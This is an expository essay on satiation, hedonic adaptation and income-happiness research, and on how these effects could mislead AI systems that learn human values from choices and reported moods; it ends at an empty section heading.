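# Satiation, hedonic adaptation and what an AI optimizing for wellbeing would learn

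## Wants, satiation, adaptation and machines that learn from choices

Satiation is the fading of enjoyment when a person consumes the same thing repeatedly. The enjoyment usually recovers after a break. Hedonic adaptation is a slower process in which a lasting change in someone's circumstances loses some or all of its effect on how they feel over months or years. Psychologists and economists have studied both for decades, mostly to find out what makes people happy and how well people predict it. The findings now also matter for AI, because developers train AI systems on evidence of what people value, such as the answers they prefer, the videos they finish or the moods they report. This is called value learning, and it serves people's wellbeing only to the extent that the system correctly infers what is good for them from that evidence. Satiation and adaptation both affect the evidence, and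 a system can misinterpret their effects.

### Three effects that look alike

Diminishing marginal utility is the idea in economics that each extra unit of something adds less benefit than the one before. Daniel Bernoulli applied it to money in the eighteenth century, and money is still the standard example. An extra $1,000 lets a cleaner pay off a frightening debt, while a surgeon hardly notices it. The effect doesn't depend on repetition or the passage of time. The surgeon would get little from the money even if she had become rich that morning, and waiting a month would not make it matter more to her.

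Redden (2015), in *Desire over Time*, defines satiation as the drop in enjoyment with repeated consumption. In one of his examples, the last forkfuls of a large piece of chocolate cake please the eater less than the first, but by next weekend she is glad of another slice. How much she likes cake at a given moment depends on how much she has had, how varied it was and how long ago she had it. Redden concludes that calling someone a chocoholic mistakes a temporary craving for an enduring trait. However, liking for an unfamiliar thing can grow with exposure.

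Hedonic adaptation is a response to lasting circumstances. A couple who move into a flat with a balcony may eat breakfast on it for the first month, then two years later use it to store bicycles. Frederick and Loewenstein (1999), in *Hedonic Adaptation*, use the term for processes that weaken the long-term emotional effect of both good and bad circumstances. Sometimes the level that a person experiences as neutral shifts. In their example, a prisoner newly placed in a seven-foot cell is miserable, and a nine-foot cell would seem hardly better. Once he is used to the small cell, he is less unhappy but *more* eager for the extra two feet. In other cases, which they call desensitization, feeling dulls overall, so the prisoner minds his cell less and also stops caring about the difference between cells. Tracking only his mood would show an improvement in both cases, but how hard he tries to get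 the larger cell would distinguish them.

*Hedonic Adaptation and the Set Point for Subjective Well-Being* reports that most people's wellbeing is fairly stable but that lasting changes do occur, so adaptation can be incomplete.

Researchers often group these effects together. Redden lists diminishing marginal utility, sensory adaptation and the loss of appetite after a meal as instances of one pattern, a weaker response after repeated exposure. That is reasonable for his purposes, but it leaves out what would bring the pleasure back, which is the useful part for anyone trying to predict what a person will want next. A break is enough to restore the pleasure of the cake, but the surgeon would have to lose her money, and the couple might need a year in a flat without a balcony.

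### What an AI could take as evidence

The most plentiful evidence about what people value is revealed choice, meaning what they pick, buy, click or keep using. Mazeika, Tang and colleagues (2022) point out in *How Would The Viewer Feel?* that video recommenders rely on watch time and engagement because these are easy to collect, but call them imperfect proxies. Momentary affect, how good or bad a person feels right now, takes more effort to measure. Researchers can give people a beeper that goes off during the day and ask them to note their current experience each time. Life evaluation is a person's overall judgement of their life, usually given as a number from 0 to 10 in a survey.

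These signals can conflict for one person on one evening. Suppose a man watches short videos until two in the morning. His choices show a strong preference for short videos, but if a beeper had prompted him to report his mood at one o'clock, he might have said he was bored and irritable. Asked the next day to rate his life, he says 7, as he did last year. An AI that maximized his viewing would have served another video, while one that maximized his mood would have stopped around midnight. His life rating would give an AI almost no information about what to do that evening.

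### Choosing a thing and enjoying it

For much of the twentieth century, economists treated people's choices as sufficient evidence of utility. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham?*, trace this to a change in the word's meaning. The philosopher Jeremy Bentham used "utility" to mean pleasure and pain. Later economists used it to mean the weight an outcome has in a person's decisions, which they infer from choices and then use to explain choices. Kahneman and colleagues call Bentham's notion *experienced utility* and the modern one *decision utility*. Economists had abandoned Bentham's notion on the grounds that nobody can measure a private feeling, and that nobody needs to because rational people will choose whatever feels best.

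Kahneman and colleagues give the counterexample of a man with profound amnesia who owns two toasters. The left one gives him a painful shock whenever he takes out the toast. By the next morning he has forgotten, so he has no preference between them. The toasters have equal decision utility for him but very different experienced utility. An observer who had only a log of which toaster he used would conclude that they were equally good, however long the log was. The amnesia makes the case extreme, but Kahneman and colleagues argue that people with ordinary memories also choose by what they remember of an experience, which can differ from what they felt during it. Their analysis applies where a separate value judgement has already picked out experience as the thing to measure, and they do not claim that pleasure is all that matters.

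Neuroscientists similarly distinguish wanting from liking. Liking is the pleasure a reward gives, while wanting is the motivation to get it, which is often triggered by a cue and need not be conscious. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) reviews the evidence that the brain's dopamine systems drive wanting but not liking. Rats that had lost 98 to 99% of the dopamine in the relevant regions never ate or drank voluntarily, but they showed the normal facial signs of enjoyment when experimenters put a sweet solution in their mouths. Wanting can also occur without liking. In one experiment, cocaine users could press one button for saline or another for a dose of cocaine too weak to feel. They reported that both buttons gave placebo, but they pressed the cocaine button more.

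In everyday satiation, unlike in special conditions such as brain damage or the use of addictive drugs, wanting and liking mostly move together. Hunger raises both the wanting and the liking of food, according to *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*. In an experiment in *Touch Satiety*, repeated stroking at one speed lowered both how pleasant volunteers found the touch and how much they wanted more of it. So when someone stops choosing something, that is fair evidence that they enjoy it less than before, though continuing to choose it is weaker evidence that they still enjoy it.

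### From choices to a reward function

Chatbot developers commonly train their systems on people's choices between two options. They fit a *reward model*, which gives each outcome a score, written r, to predict how much people will approve of it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) showed that this works for Atari games and simulated robots. Contractors watched pairs of clips of a program's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and said which they preferred. The reward model, a neural network, was adjusted to fit their answers, and the program learned to get high scores from it while contractors compared new clips. For most of the tasks, between fifteen minutes and five hours of human time was enough. With chatbots, people compare two answers to the same prompt.

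The link between scores and choices is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats it as the canonical basis for reward models:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Here P(A over B) is the probability that a person picks A over B, and exp is the exponential function. Suppose r(A) is 2 and r(B) is 1. The gap is 1, exp(−1) is about 0.37, and 1 divided by 1.37 is about 0.73, so the probability of picking A is about 73%. A gap of zero gives even odds, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' points predicts who will win.

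The data contain only people's choices, so training uses the formula in reverse to infer the scores. If people chose A over B in 80 comparisons out of 100, the score gap that makes this record most probable is the natural logarithm of 80/20, or about 1.39. With thousands of items, training fits all the pairs at once by minimizing the sum of −log P over the choices people made. Christiano and colleagues also allowed a 10% chance that a rater answers at random, since people make mistakes even when one option is far better.

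A reward model's predicted preference between two options depends only on the difference between their scores. Scores of 102 and 101 give the same 73% chance that people prefer the first option as scores of 2 and 1, so the comparisons don't fix a zero point. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, therefore warns against reading a raw score as an absolute utility. A reward model can capture that people prefer A to B without containing any information about whether either is good for them.

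*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that the formula is also economists' binary logit, the standard model of a choice between two options. A reward model fitted to choices therefore estimates decision utility. The formula works just as well for judgments about feelings, so what r stands for depends on the question people were answering. Mazeika and colleagues asked annotators which of two short videos was more pleasant, kept the pairs on which at least eight out of nine agreed, and fitted a score for each video with the same logistic loss. Their best model put 86.7% of the test pairs in the right order.

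Inverse reinforcement learning, for which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published algorithms in 2000, takes a person's behaviour and searches for a reward function that would explain it, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning takes a reward function and searches for behaviour that earns a high reward. Suppose a woman walks to work every day by a street that takes four minutes longer and passes a bakery. The algorithm tries candidate reward functions, works out which route a person with each of them would take, and keeps the ones that make her actual route likely. Here those would give more weight to bread, or perhaps a quieter street, than to four minutes of her time. Several candidates usually fit, so the method needs further assumptions about how well people pursue what they want. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) notes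 that reward-learning methods generally assume near-rational choice with full information. Under that assumption, an algorithm can wrongly infer that a poor chess player is trying to lose. A later variant, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, treats the person and the machine as players in a game who both aim to maximize the person's reward.

### The assumption that the reward stays put

In their usual form, all these methods treat r as fixed. A slice of cake gets the same score whether the person has eaten nothing since breakfast or has just had three slices. Carroll and colleagues find this assumption throughout existing alignment techniques (methods for making AI systems act as people want), which model a person's preferences with a single static reward function. A *static learner* is a learner that makes this assumption.

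A related assumption is that comparisons are independent of each other. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists this among the conditions behind the Bradley-Terry formula and adds that these conditions often fail in practice. Satiation violates independence because each thing a person consumes changes their preferences for the next choice, and collecting more data will not fix this.

*Worth the work?* reports this effect in an experiment with monkeys. The researchers offered the animals the same two juice rewards, 0.2 and 0.25 millilitres, throughout a session. Thirsty monkeys strongly preferred the larger reward, but they chose the smaller one more often as they drank. If the share of choices for the larger reward fell from, for example, 90% to 60%, the gap in the logistic formula would shrink from 2.2 to 0.4 with no change in the juice. The researchers split each session into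 four parts by the volume drunk and estimated a separate utility function for each. In both animals, utility fell as the session went on. A static learner would fit one gap to the whole session, which would be too small when the animal was thirsty and too large once it was sated.

Adaptation causes the same difficulty. Frederick and Loewenstein work through a simple model in which a person's neutral level each day is halfway between the previous day's neutral level and the previous day's outcome. For a salesman used to three sales a day, five sales on Tuesday are two above neutral, so he has a good day. He then makes twelve sales on Wednesday and four on Thursday, which raises his neutral level to six by Friday, when five sales would leave him one below it. No single value of r for "five sales" fits both Tuesday and Friday.

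A system that adds up rewards over time also makes this assumption. Christiano and colleagues score a clip by summing the rewards of its moments, which works only if the worth of one moment does not depend on the others. In an example from Kahneman and colleagues, whether a strenuous afternoon walk is better than reading a book depends on whether the person spent the morning playing tennis or at a computer. Their own theory also sums over time, but it sums feelings measured at each instant, which already reflect the effect of the morning in a way that a list of activities does not.

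Mathematically, r can depend on the past. Christiano and colleagues let the reward in their Atari experiments depend on the last four observations, and they note that it could depend on the whole sequence. One can fit r(A, h), where h is the person's history, but h is hard to get in practice. A chatbot's reward model usually receives the earlier part of the conversation, but it has no record of what the user read yesterday or had for lunch.

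Carroll and colleagues doubt that a person's reward function has changed when she declines a second breakfast straight after the first. They would generally prefer not to count satiation as such a change, but excluding it means separating it from the person's preferences, which current methods do not do. They also think that adding the person's state to the input does not settle the matter, because it lets a model describe how evaluations shift but leaves open which evaluation an AI should serve when they conflict. With cake the conflict is slight, since the eater would agree before and after the meal that cake is best when she is hungry. It is more serious for Frederick and Loewenstein's prisoner, who may judge the same cell very differently on his first day and after years inside.

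## Surveys of income and happiness

An AI learning how much money matters to people could begin with surveys, since researchers have asked hundreds of thousands of people about their income and happiness. They usually present the answers as an income-happiness curve, which shows average reported wellbeing at each income level. Most of these surveys are cross-sectional, meaning they compare different people at one time and do not follow the same people as their incomes change.

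The psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the economist Angus Deaton made the best-known claim about income and happiness, which is that happiness stops rising with income above about $75,000 a year. The claim turned out to apply to far fewer people than they thought.

### The $75,000 plateau

*High income improves evaluation of life but not emotional well-being* (Kahneman and Deaton, 2010) analyses more than 450,000 responses to a telephone survey in which the polling company Gallup interviewed about 1,000 Americans a day. Gallup asked yes-or-no questions about whether people had experienced various feelings "during a lot of the day yesterday". Kahneman and Deaton averaged the answers about happiness, enjoyment and smiling into a score for positive feelings, and the answers about worry and sadness into a score for negative feelings. Gallup also asked people to evaluate their life by placing it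 on a ladder from 0 (the worst possible life for them) to 10 (the best).

Ladder ratings rose steadily with income across the whole range, but feelings improved only up to a point. The evidence for this plateau comes from comparing the top two income groups, $90,000 to $120,000 and above $120,000. Their scores for positive feelings differed by 0.0035 on a scale from 0 to 1, which was not statistically significant even with more than 110,000 people in the two groups. On the ladder, the richer group was 0.23 of a step higher, a clear difference. People earning $60,000 to $90,000 reported fewer positive feelings than the group above them, so Kahneman and Deaton inferred that the plateau began somewhere in that band. Their figure of $75,000 is the band's midpoint.

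An AI trained on these answers would have treated income above $75,000 as worthless if it maximized people's reports of how they felt the day before, but not if it maximized their ladder ratings.

### Asking people how they feel right now

Killingsworth (2021), in *Experienced well-being rises with income, even above $75,000 per year*, measured momentary affect more directly. He used a smartphone app to ask people at random times of day "How do you feel right now?", with answers on a continuous scale from "Very bad" to "Very good". He collected about 1.7 million reports from 33,391 employed American adults and averaged each person's reports. Happiness rose with the logarithm of income at almost the same rate above and below the supposed threshold. For each unit of log income (a bit less than a tripling of income), it rose by 0.109 standard deviations among people earning up to $80,000 and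 by 0.110 among those earning more.

Gallup's sample was more representative than Killingsworth's. His participants were volunteers with a median age of 33, and only 36% were men. But their incomes closely matched the census distribution, and their life satisfaction rose with income much as it does in representative surveys. Killingsworth thought the answer scales were more likely than the samples to explain the conflicting results.

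Yes-or-no questions can produce a *ceiling effect*, which occurs when so many people give the highest possible answer that a measure cannot register further improvement. A woman who enjoyed most of yesterday would answer yes to a question about enjoyment, and would give the same answer if she had enjoyed it twice as much. Killingsworth calculated that in the studies that had found a plateau, over 70% of even the poorest people's responses about positive feelings were at the maximum, as were well over 80% of responses at higher incomes. On his own scale, only 5.5% of reports were at the maximum.

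### How the two results fit together

Kahneman and Killingsworth then reanalysed the smartphone data together, with the psychologist Barbara Mellers as arbiter. *Income and emotional well-being* (Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers, 2023) compares the Gallup questions to a dementia test that nearly all healthy people pass. Such a test can distinguish mild from severe dementia, but not a quick mind from an average one. Similarly, the Gallup questions could identify unhappy people but could hardly distinguish between degrees of happiness.

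A rough calculation shows that the ceiling does not fully explain the plateau. Killingsworth's slope predicts that people earning $165,000 will be about a twentieth of a standard deviation happier than people earning $105,000. In the high-income groups, positive feelings averaged 89% of the maximum. If happiness follows a bell curve, moving everyone up by that much would have raised the average to nearly 90%. Kahneman and Deaton had enough respondents to detect such a rise, but they found less than half of it. So the people near the line between yes and no, who are among the least happy, must have gained less than everyone else.

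Killingsworth and colleagues checked this with *quantile regression*, which estimates happiness at a chosen position in the distribution for each income, rather than the average. For example, it can fit a line through the scores of people who rank 15% of the way from least happy to happiest at each income. They fitted lines for several positions and let each line bend at $100,000, roughly the 2010 threshold adjusted for inflation.

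At the 15th percentile of happiness, a doubling of income went with about 1.3 more points on a 100-point happiness scale below $100,000, but only 0.2 points above it, which was indistinguishable from zero. At the 30th percentile the figures were about 0.9 and 0.8. At the 85th percentile, happiness rose faster above $100,000 than below. The flattening was confined to roughly the least happy fifth of people, and Killingsworth had found a straight line for the average partly because this flattening was offset by the steeper rise among happier people. Killingsworth and colleagues suggest that money may not relieve the miseries that remain above $100,000, such as bereavement or clinical depression.

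The same ceiling could mislead an AI whose only feedback is whether users were satisfied. Once most users answer yes, the data can't show further improvements for them, so what the AI learns about users in general comes mostly from the unhappy minority.

### How far up the line goes

Killingsworth (2024) reports in *The Price of Happiness* that average happiness in a large American sample rose almost linearly with log income from $10,000 to over $500,000 a year. Across income groups, the correlation with log income was 0.98 to 0.99 for both momentary feelings and life satisfaction.

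Some doubt remains about the top of the income range. Bennedsen (2024), in *Income and emotional well-being*, objected that the joint reanalysis had fixed the bend at $100,000 in advance. Using the same data, Bennedsen tried different break points and found that the one with the smallest squared errors lay between $175,000 and $250,000. Above it, happiness was flat at every percentile tested, including the happiest. The correlations of 0.98 to 0.99 don't rule this out. Across the 15 income brackets in these data, a curve that rose linearly with log income up to $200,000 and then went flat would still have a correlation of about 0.96 with log income.

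But Bennedsen's plateau rests on only three brackets and about 3,000 people, a small sample for measuring so small a slope, and Bennedsen calls for more research before drawing firm conclusions. Studies of wealthy people also disagree. In his 2024 report, Killingsworth describes a comparison with people of high net worth in which happiness appeared to keep rising well beyond incomes of $500,000. In *The Happiness of Millionaires*, Donnelly, Zheng and colleagues surveyed two samples of more than four thousand millionaires and found that the richer ones were happier only above about $8 million in one sample and $10 million in the other, and then only modestly. None of these results supports a plateau at $75,000 for the average person, since Bennedsen's curve also rises well past that point.

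A news article from October 2026, Lagidze's *In a 92-country survey of nearly 54,000 people, well-being kept rising*, extended the claim of no plateau to the rest of the world. It was based on *Global Mental Wealth* (2026), a paper by Ruggeri, Valenzuela-Catarí and 259 others, including Lagidze. Between June and August 2025, 53,799 people, most of them online, rated ten statements such as "I feel full of energy" from 1 to 7. The paper's abstract is more modest than the article's headline, reporting a positive trend for income but also "languishing" mental health in higher-income countries.

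Both can be true, because richer people may do better than their neighbours even if richer countries do not do better than poorer ones. The Easterlin paradox, in which countries grow richer without growing happier, involves a similar distinction. An AI that pooled all the answers and ignored nationality could underestimate the link between income and wellbeing within each country. The sociologist Rutar (2026) notes in *Individualist societies aren’t more depressed and anxious* that people in the highest income bracket had better wellbeing but that no single trait strongly predicted mental health. The ten statements also cover support from other people and a sense that one's activities are worthwhile, so the total score measures neither momentary affect nor life evaluation. These results add breadth to the American findings but can't settle a dispute about daily feelings.

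### A near-perfect correlation and a weak one

Among individuals in the 2021 data, the correlation between log income and momentary happiness was only 0.09, and for life satisfaction it was 0.17. A correlation of 0.09 means that differences in income account for less than 1% of the variation in momentary happiness between people, so the correlation of 0.98 does not show that income nearly determines happiness.

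The two figures differ because averaging removes almost everything else that affects happiness. One person earning $60,000 may be newly in love and another may have a bad back, but such differences mostly cancel in their bracket's average. Killingsworth's 33,391 participants fell into 15 income brackets, or about 2,200 people per bracket, so chance shifts a bracket's average by only about 0.02 standard deviations (1 divided by the square root of 2,200). The slope of about 0.11 produces a difference of roughly 0.4 standard deviations between the lowest and highest brackets, about twenty times the chance variation. The averages therefore lie close to a line even though individuals are scattered far above and below it.

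Median happiness was about five points higher on the 100-point scale at a household income of $250,000 than at $15,000. If happiness follows a bell curve of the same width in both groups, a randomly chosen person from the richer group would be happier than one from the poorer group only about 59% of the time. According to Killingsworth and colleagues, a roughly fourfold difference in income mattered about as much in the Gallup data as whether it was the weekend, and less than a third as much as a headache.

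An AI could predict the average happiness of 2,000 people from their incomes fairly well and still be almost useless at guessing which of two users is happier. How steeply happiness rises with income also varies between people. Killingsworth found in 2021 that the slope was over four times as steep for people who rated money as relatively important to them as for those who rated it relatively unimportant.

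### What an extra $1,000 adds

The straight line against log income has the form

happiness = a + b × ln(income)

where ln is the natural logarithm and a and b are numbers fitted to the data. Extra money adds b × ln(new income ÷ old income), so what counts is the percentage increase. An extra $1,000 raises an income of $20,000 by 5% and adds ln(1.05) = 0.049 units, each worth b points of happiness. It raises an income of $200,000 by 0.5% and adds ln(1.005) = 0.0050 units. The poorer person gains about ten times as much.

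The five-point gap between $15,000 and $250,000 implies that b is about 1.8 points, because ln(250/15) is about 2.8. The $1,000 is then worth about 0.09 points to the poorer person and 0.009 to the richer one.

This curve never goes flat, though it can look flat when income is plotted in dollars. Going from $20,000 to $60,000 adds as much happiness as going from $60,000 to $180,000, but the second step takes three times as many dollars. Kahneman and Deaton warned that many people had mistaken this bend for a plateau. They used log income, so the plateau they reported did not come from that mistake.

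Suppose an AI hands out $1,000 grants to maximize total happiness, and assumes that the curve shows the effect of money on happiness. The table gives the gain from one grant in units of log income, first if happiness rises with the logarithm of income at every level, and then if it stops rising at $75,000.

| Recipient's income | Gain under a logarithm | Gain under a plateau |
|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | 0.049 | 0.049 |
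| $70,000 | 0.014 | 0.014 |
| $90,000 | 0.011 | 0 |
| $200,000 | 0.0050 | 0 |
| $400,000 | 0.0025 | 0 |

Under either curve, the AI would start by giving each grant to whoever was poorest at that point. With a logarithmic curve, it would always continue this way. With a plateau, it would do so only until everyone had $75,000. After that, it would place equal value on giving the remaining money to someone on $90,000, giving it to someone on $400,000, or destroying it.

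The two curves have more sharply different implications for taking money away. Suppose the AI could take $225,000 from someone earning $300,000, leaving them with $75,000. Under a plateau, this wouldn't reduce their happiness, so the AI would do it even to fund a single $1,000 grant and waste the rest. Under a logarithm, it would reduce their happiness by ln(4) = 1.39 units, far more than the 0.049 units one $1,000 grant would add for someone earning $20,000. But 225 such grants would add about 11 units, so the AI would favour the transfer if it spread the money that way. This calculation leaves out any effect on how much people work and counts a point of happiness equally whoever gets it.

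Advising one person about income is different from dividing money between people. In his 2024 report, Killingsworth points out that incomes vary in proportion, so people with higher incomes tend to weigh larger sums. A 10% raise adds ln(1.1) = 0.095 to log income whether someone earns $30,000 or $300,000. A career adviser that assumed happiness plateaus at $75,000 would tell anyone earning more than that that no raise was worth a longer commute. One that assumed happiness rises with log income would count a raise from $100,000 to $150,000 as a gain of about 0.7 points, which a bad enough commute could still outweigh.

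### Differences between people and the effects of money

All these calculations treat the difference in happiness between richer and poorer people as the effect of giving people money, but a cross-sectional survey can't show that money caused the difference. If cheerful people got promoted more often and money had no effect on happiness, a survey could still find exactly the curve that Killingsworth found. The AI would predict that giving $10,000 to someone with an income of $20,000 would add about 0.7 points, but the true effect would be zero. Good health could also produce the curve if it made people both happier and better able to earn.

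In his 2021 study, Killingsworth adjusted for age, gender, marriage and education, and most of the link between income and happiness remained. Those four factors are therefore unlikely to explain the whole link, but temperament and health still might. People's sense of control over their lives could statistically account for 74% of it. Money may well give people more control, but feeling in control may also help people earn more. Studies of lottery prizes and cash grants provide better evidence of whether money causes happiness.

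In a later analysis of more than 1.8 million reports, described in Knowledge at Wharton's *More money makes people happier but not at work*, Killingsworth found that happiness rose with income when people were not working but did not rise while they were at work. UNSW BusinessThink's *More money makes people happier, but not at work* reports his suggestion that better-paid jobs may bring longer hours and more stress, which cancel out the benefits of the pay. If so, the curve relating income to happiness understates what a cash grant would do, because a grant doesn't add hours or stress. An AI that steered people into better-paid jobs would then be giving them the longer hours and stress along with the pay.

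The Wellbeing Research Centre's *Income rank predicts wellbeing worldwide, but social capital can buffer its effects* (2026) reports that income rank predicts wellbeing better than the amount a person earns. If only rank mattered, raising everyone's income by 10% would not change wellbeing, because everyone would keep the same rank. The logarithmic curve predicts a gain of 0.095 units per person. The curve would also miss the loss to a neighbour whom a grant recipient overtakes. Comparing people's scores also assumes that rich and poor people mean the same thing by 70 out of 100.

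The quantile results are especially easy to misuse because they compare different people at each income. Someone at the 15th percentile of happiness for their income who received a grant might not stay at that percentile. Above $100,000 the slope is steepest among the happiest people, so a naive AI distributing money at that level would give it to those who were already happiest. Killingsworth told Penn Today that "if you're rich and miserable, more money won't help", which goes further than these data allow. In their paper, Killingsworth and colleagues state more carefully that they are only describing associations between different people.

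Because of hedonic adaptation, the measured effect of income also depends on when people are asked. Kahneman and Deaton stressed that their plateau did not mean people would be indifferent to a raise from $100,000 to $150,000. They expected a raise to bring real pleasure that would probably fade. Most people in a survey have had some time to get used to their income, so the curve largely reflects the effect that remains after they adapt. An AI that gave someone money and asked about their mood the following week would instead measure their early reaction, and could easily conclude that money matters much more than the curve implies.

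## Studies that follow people and countries over time

Researchers need ratings from the same people before and after a change to separate their first reaction from the lasting effect. The study that made hedonic adaptation famous collected ratings only after the change.

### Lottery winners and accident victims

In 1978, the psychologists Philip Brickman, Dan Coates and Ronnie Janoff-Bulman compared 22 winners of large lottery prizes, 29 people paralysed in accidents, and 22 controls. On a scale from 0 to 5, the winners rated their present happiness at 4.00 on average, the controls at 3.82 and the accident victims at 2.96.

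The winners' small lead over the controls was not statistically significant, but Diener, Lucas and Scollon (2006), in *Beyond the Hedonic Treadmill*, calculated that the accident victims were about 0.75 standard deviations less happy than the controls, a gap most psychologists would consider large. Popular accounts often cite these numbers as proof that people get used to anything, though only the winners' results fit that claim. Prati and Senik (2026), in *Is It Possible to Raise National Happiness?*, think the confusion may come from a remark in the original paper that the accident victims seemed much less unhappy than one might have expected. Diener and colleagues point out that such a result mostly shows how badly other people predict life with a disability.

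The study could not have shown adaptation even if all three groups had been equally happy, because nobody had measured their happiness beforehand. Lucas, Clark and colleagues (2003), in *Reexamining Adaptation and the Set Point Model of Happiness*, suggest that the accident victims might have been young, active athletes who were happier than average before they were hurt. If so, their happiness had dropped more than the comparison implies.

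The groups were also too small to reliably detect the kind of effect that money usually has. With 22 people in each group, a study would miss a true difference of 0.4 standard deviations about three times in four. That is the gap between Killingsworth's lowest and highest income brackets. Later lottery studies have had much larger samples.

### The baseline theory

Brickman and another psychologist, Donald Campbell, had already proposed in 1971 that people live on a *hedonic treadmill*, reacting briefly to good and bad events and then returning to neutral. In the later *baseline* or *set-point* theory, each person returns to their own level, which depends partly on inherited temperament. If the strongest form of this theory were true, an AI could do nobody any lasting good or harm.

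People seem to have some kind of personal level of wellbeing. Diener and colleagues cite research in which, among twins raised apart, identical twins were much more alike in wellbeing than fraternal twins. The level is usually above neutral, since people in about three quarters of the samples in one review reported more positive than negative feelings.

However, the level can change. In a large German survey, people's life satisfaction correlated at 0.51 with their answer two years later but only at 0.37 with their answer eight years later. If people fluctuated around a fixed level, the longer gap should have made little difference. Over 17 years of the same survey, 24% of people had a significant change in average life satisfaction between the first five years and the last five. For about 9%, the change was roughly two standard deviations or more.

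### Before and after a wedding

A panel study interviews the same people repeatedly, so it can include data from before an event that nobody expected. The German Socio-Economic Panel has asked people every year since 1984 how satisfied they are with their lives, on a scale from 0 to 10. Lucas and colleagues used data from its first 15 years, which covered more than 24,000 people. Of these, 1,761 married during the study and stayed married.

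The researchers defined each person's baseline as their average satisfaction two or more years before the wedding. From the year before the wedding through the year after it, satisfaction was 0.23 points above this baseline. From the second year after the wedding, it was 0.006 points below, with a standard error of 0.038, so any lasting effect on average satisfaction was probably smaller than a tenth of a point.

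An AI could easily misjudge the effect of marriage by choosing a different comparison. Satisfaction had already risen by nearly 0.2 points in the year before the wedding. If the AI's records began when the couple booked the venue, it would see their satisfaction fall over the next few years and conclude that marriage makes people unhappy. If it compared married people with everyone else, it would give marriage too much credit, because people who later married were already almost 0.3 points more satisfied than average while single.

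The long-run change also varied widely from person to person, with a standard deviation of about one point, which is large for this scale. A gain of one standard deviation would move someone from the 45th percentile of satisfaction to the 75th, and an equal loss would move them down to the 23rd. People who reacted strongly at the time of the wedding tended to be well above their baseline years later. An AI that had learned only the average would predict that marrying makes no long-run difference for any couple. Some of the variation would have occurred without marriage, because single people's satisfaction also drifts over the years.

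Other researchers have questioned whether the baseline was low enough. *Do people really adapt to marriage?* points out that many couples live together before they marry. If moving in together had already made them happier, the baseline would include part of the benefit, and a lasting gain would look like no gain. The article also notes that analyses of birth cohorts in another national survey contradicted the finding of complete adaptation.

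### Losing a job, a spouse or good health

Bad events often have longer effects. Lucas, Clark and colleagues (2004), in *Unemployment alters the set point for life satisfaction*, found that people in the German panel reacted strongly to losing their jobs and, on average, recovered only partly, even after they found new work. People who had been unemployed before reacted just as strongly to a new spell, which counts against the idea that people get used to unemployment.

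Diener and colleagues report that widows and widowers came closer to a full recovery, but had still not quite reached it after about eight years. They also describe a study by Richard Lucas, who followed people in two national panels for an average of seven years before and seven years after they became disabled. Those with a certified disability of 100% fell 1.20 standard deviations below their earlier satisfaction, and Lucas found very little adaptation. Andrew Oswald and Nattavudh Powdthavee found more adaptation in a 2008 study of British panel data. They estimated that people recover between 30% and 50% of the initial loss, depending on how severe the disability is.

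Researchers disagree about some of the other losses. *Adaptation and the Set-Point Model of Subjective Well-Being*, a review of large panel studies, lists divorce, the death of a spouse, unemployment and disability as events with lasting effects. But in *Lags and Leads in Life Satisfaction*, Clark, Diener and colleagues (2008) used twenty years of the German panel and could not reject the hypothesis that people adapt completely to divorce, widowhood, marriage, the birth of a child or a layoff. The clear exception was unemployment among men, who showed little sign of adapting to it. The same four researchers had written the marriage and unemployment papers.

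Failing to reject complete adaptation is much weaker evidence than showing that it happens. If only a few dozen widows answer the survey ten years after being widowed, and their answers vary widely, the data could be consistent with both a full recovery and a lasting drop of half a point. An AI that recorded every statistically insignificant effect as zero would treat such a drop as harmless.

A 2012 meta-analysis by Maike Luhmann and colleagues combined longitudinal results from 188 publications on eight life events, including marriage, bereavement, childbirth and retirement. The effects varied widely between events and did not depend simply on whether people consider the event desirable. Most events affected how people evaluated their lives more strongly and more consistently than they affected everyday feelings. An AI that tracked only people's moods would therefore tend to underestimate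 how much these events affect how people judge their lives.

The AI would make a far larger error if it learned how people adapt to one event and applied that to another. Suppose it learns from weddings that people are back to normal after about three years, and then has to value preventing an accident that would leave someone fully disabled. A drop of 1.20 standard deviations is about 1.9 points on the German panel's scale. If the drop lasts 30 years, the total loss is about 56 point-years, but an AI that assumed recovery after three years would count less than 6. It would give preventing the accident about a tenth of its proper value.

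### The Easterlin paradox

The Easterlin paradox is a similar puzzle about whole countries. In 1974, the economist Richard Easterlin reported that richer people are happier than poorer people at any one time, but average happiness hardly rises as a country grows richer over decades. This is surprising because the income-happiness curve seems to imply that economic growth will make people happier.

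Easterlin's explanation is that people's aspirations rise with their incomes. A family that buys its first car in 1960 may be delighted with it. By 1990 the family has two cars, considers that normal and would like a bigger house. If satisfaction depends on the gap between what people have and what they want, it stays the same when both increase together. Easterlin also pointed to comparison with others, since people's ranks stay the same when everyone's income rises.

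In 2008 the economists Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers reported that happiness did tend to rise with national income over time. Japan had been a standard example of growth without rising happiness, but they showed that the wording of the Japanese survey had changed. Within the periods when it stayed the same, happiness and income rose together. Easterlin replied that such short periods mostly capture booms and recessions, when happiness moves with the economy, and can't establish a long-run trend. Other critics note that the incomes of typical American households have grown much more slowly than those of the richest tenth, so most Americans have gained less than the national figures suggest.

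The paradox also does not hold everywhere. Prati and Senik note that happiness has been flat in most developed countries and in some fast-growing ones, such as India, but not in China or in Central and Eastern Europe.

Part of the difficulty is that the expected rise is small. Killingsworth's correlation between log income and life satisfaction suggests, very roughly, that tripling income should raise the average rating on Gallup's ladder by a little under half a step. American income per person almost tripled between 1959 and 2008, and the average rating rose from 6.58 to 7.28. That increase of 0.70 looks more than large enough to match the prediction.

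But the increases came when the data switched from one set of surveys to another. The average jumped from 6.67 to 7.18 between 2005 and 2006, when one Gallup survey replaced another. Prati and Senik found no clear trend within any of the three sets. An AI that combined the sets without noticing the switches could mistake a change of questionnaire for half a century of progress.

### When a 7 stops meaning the same thing

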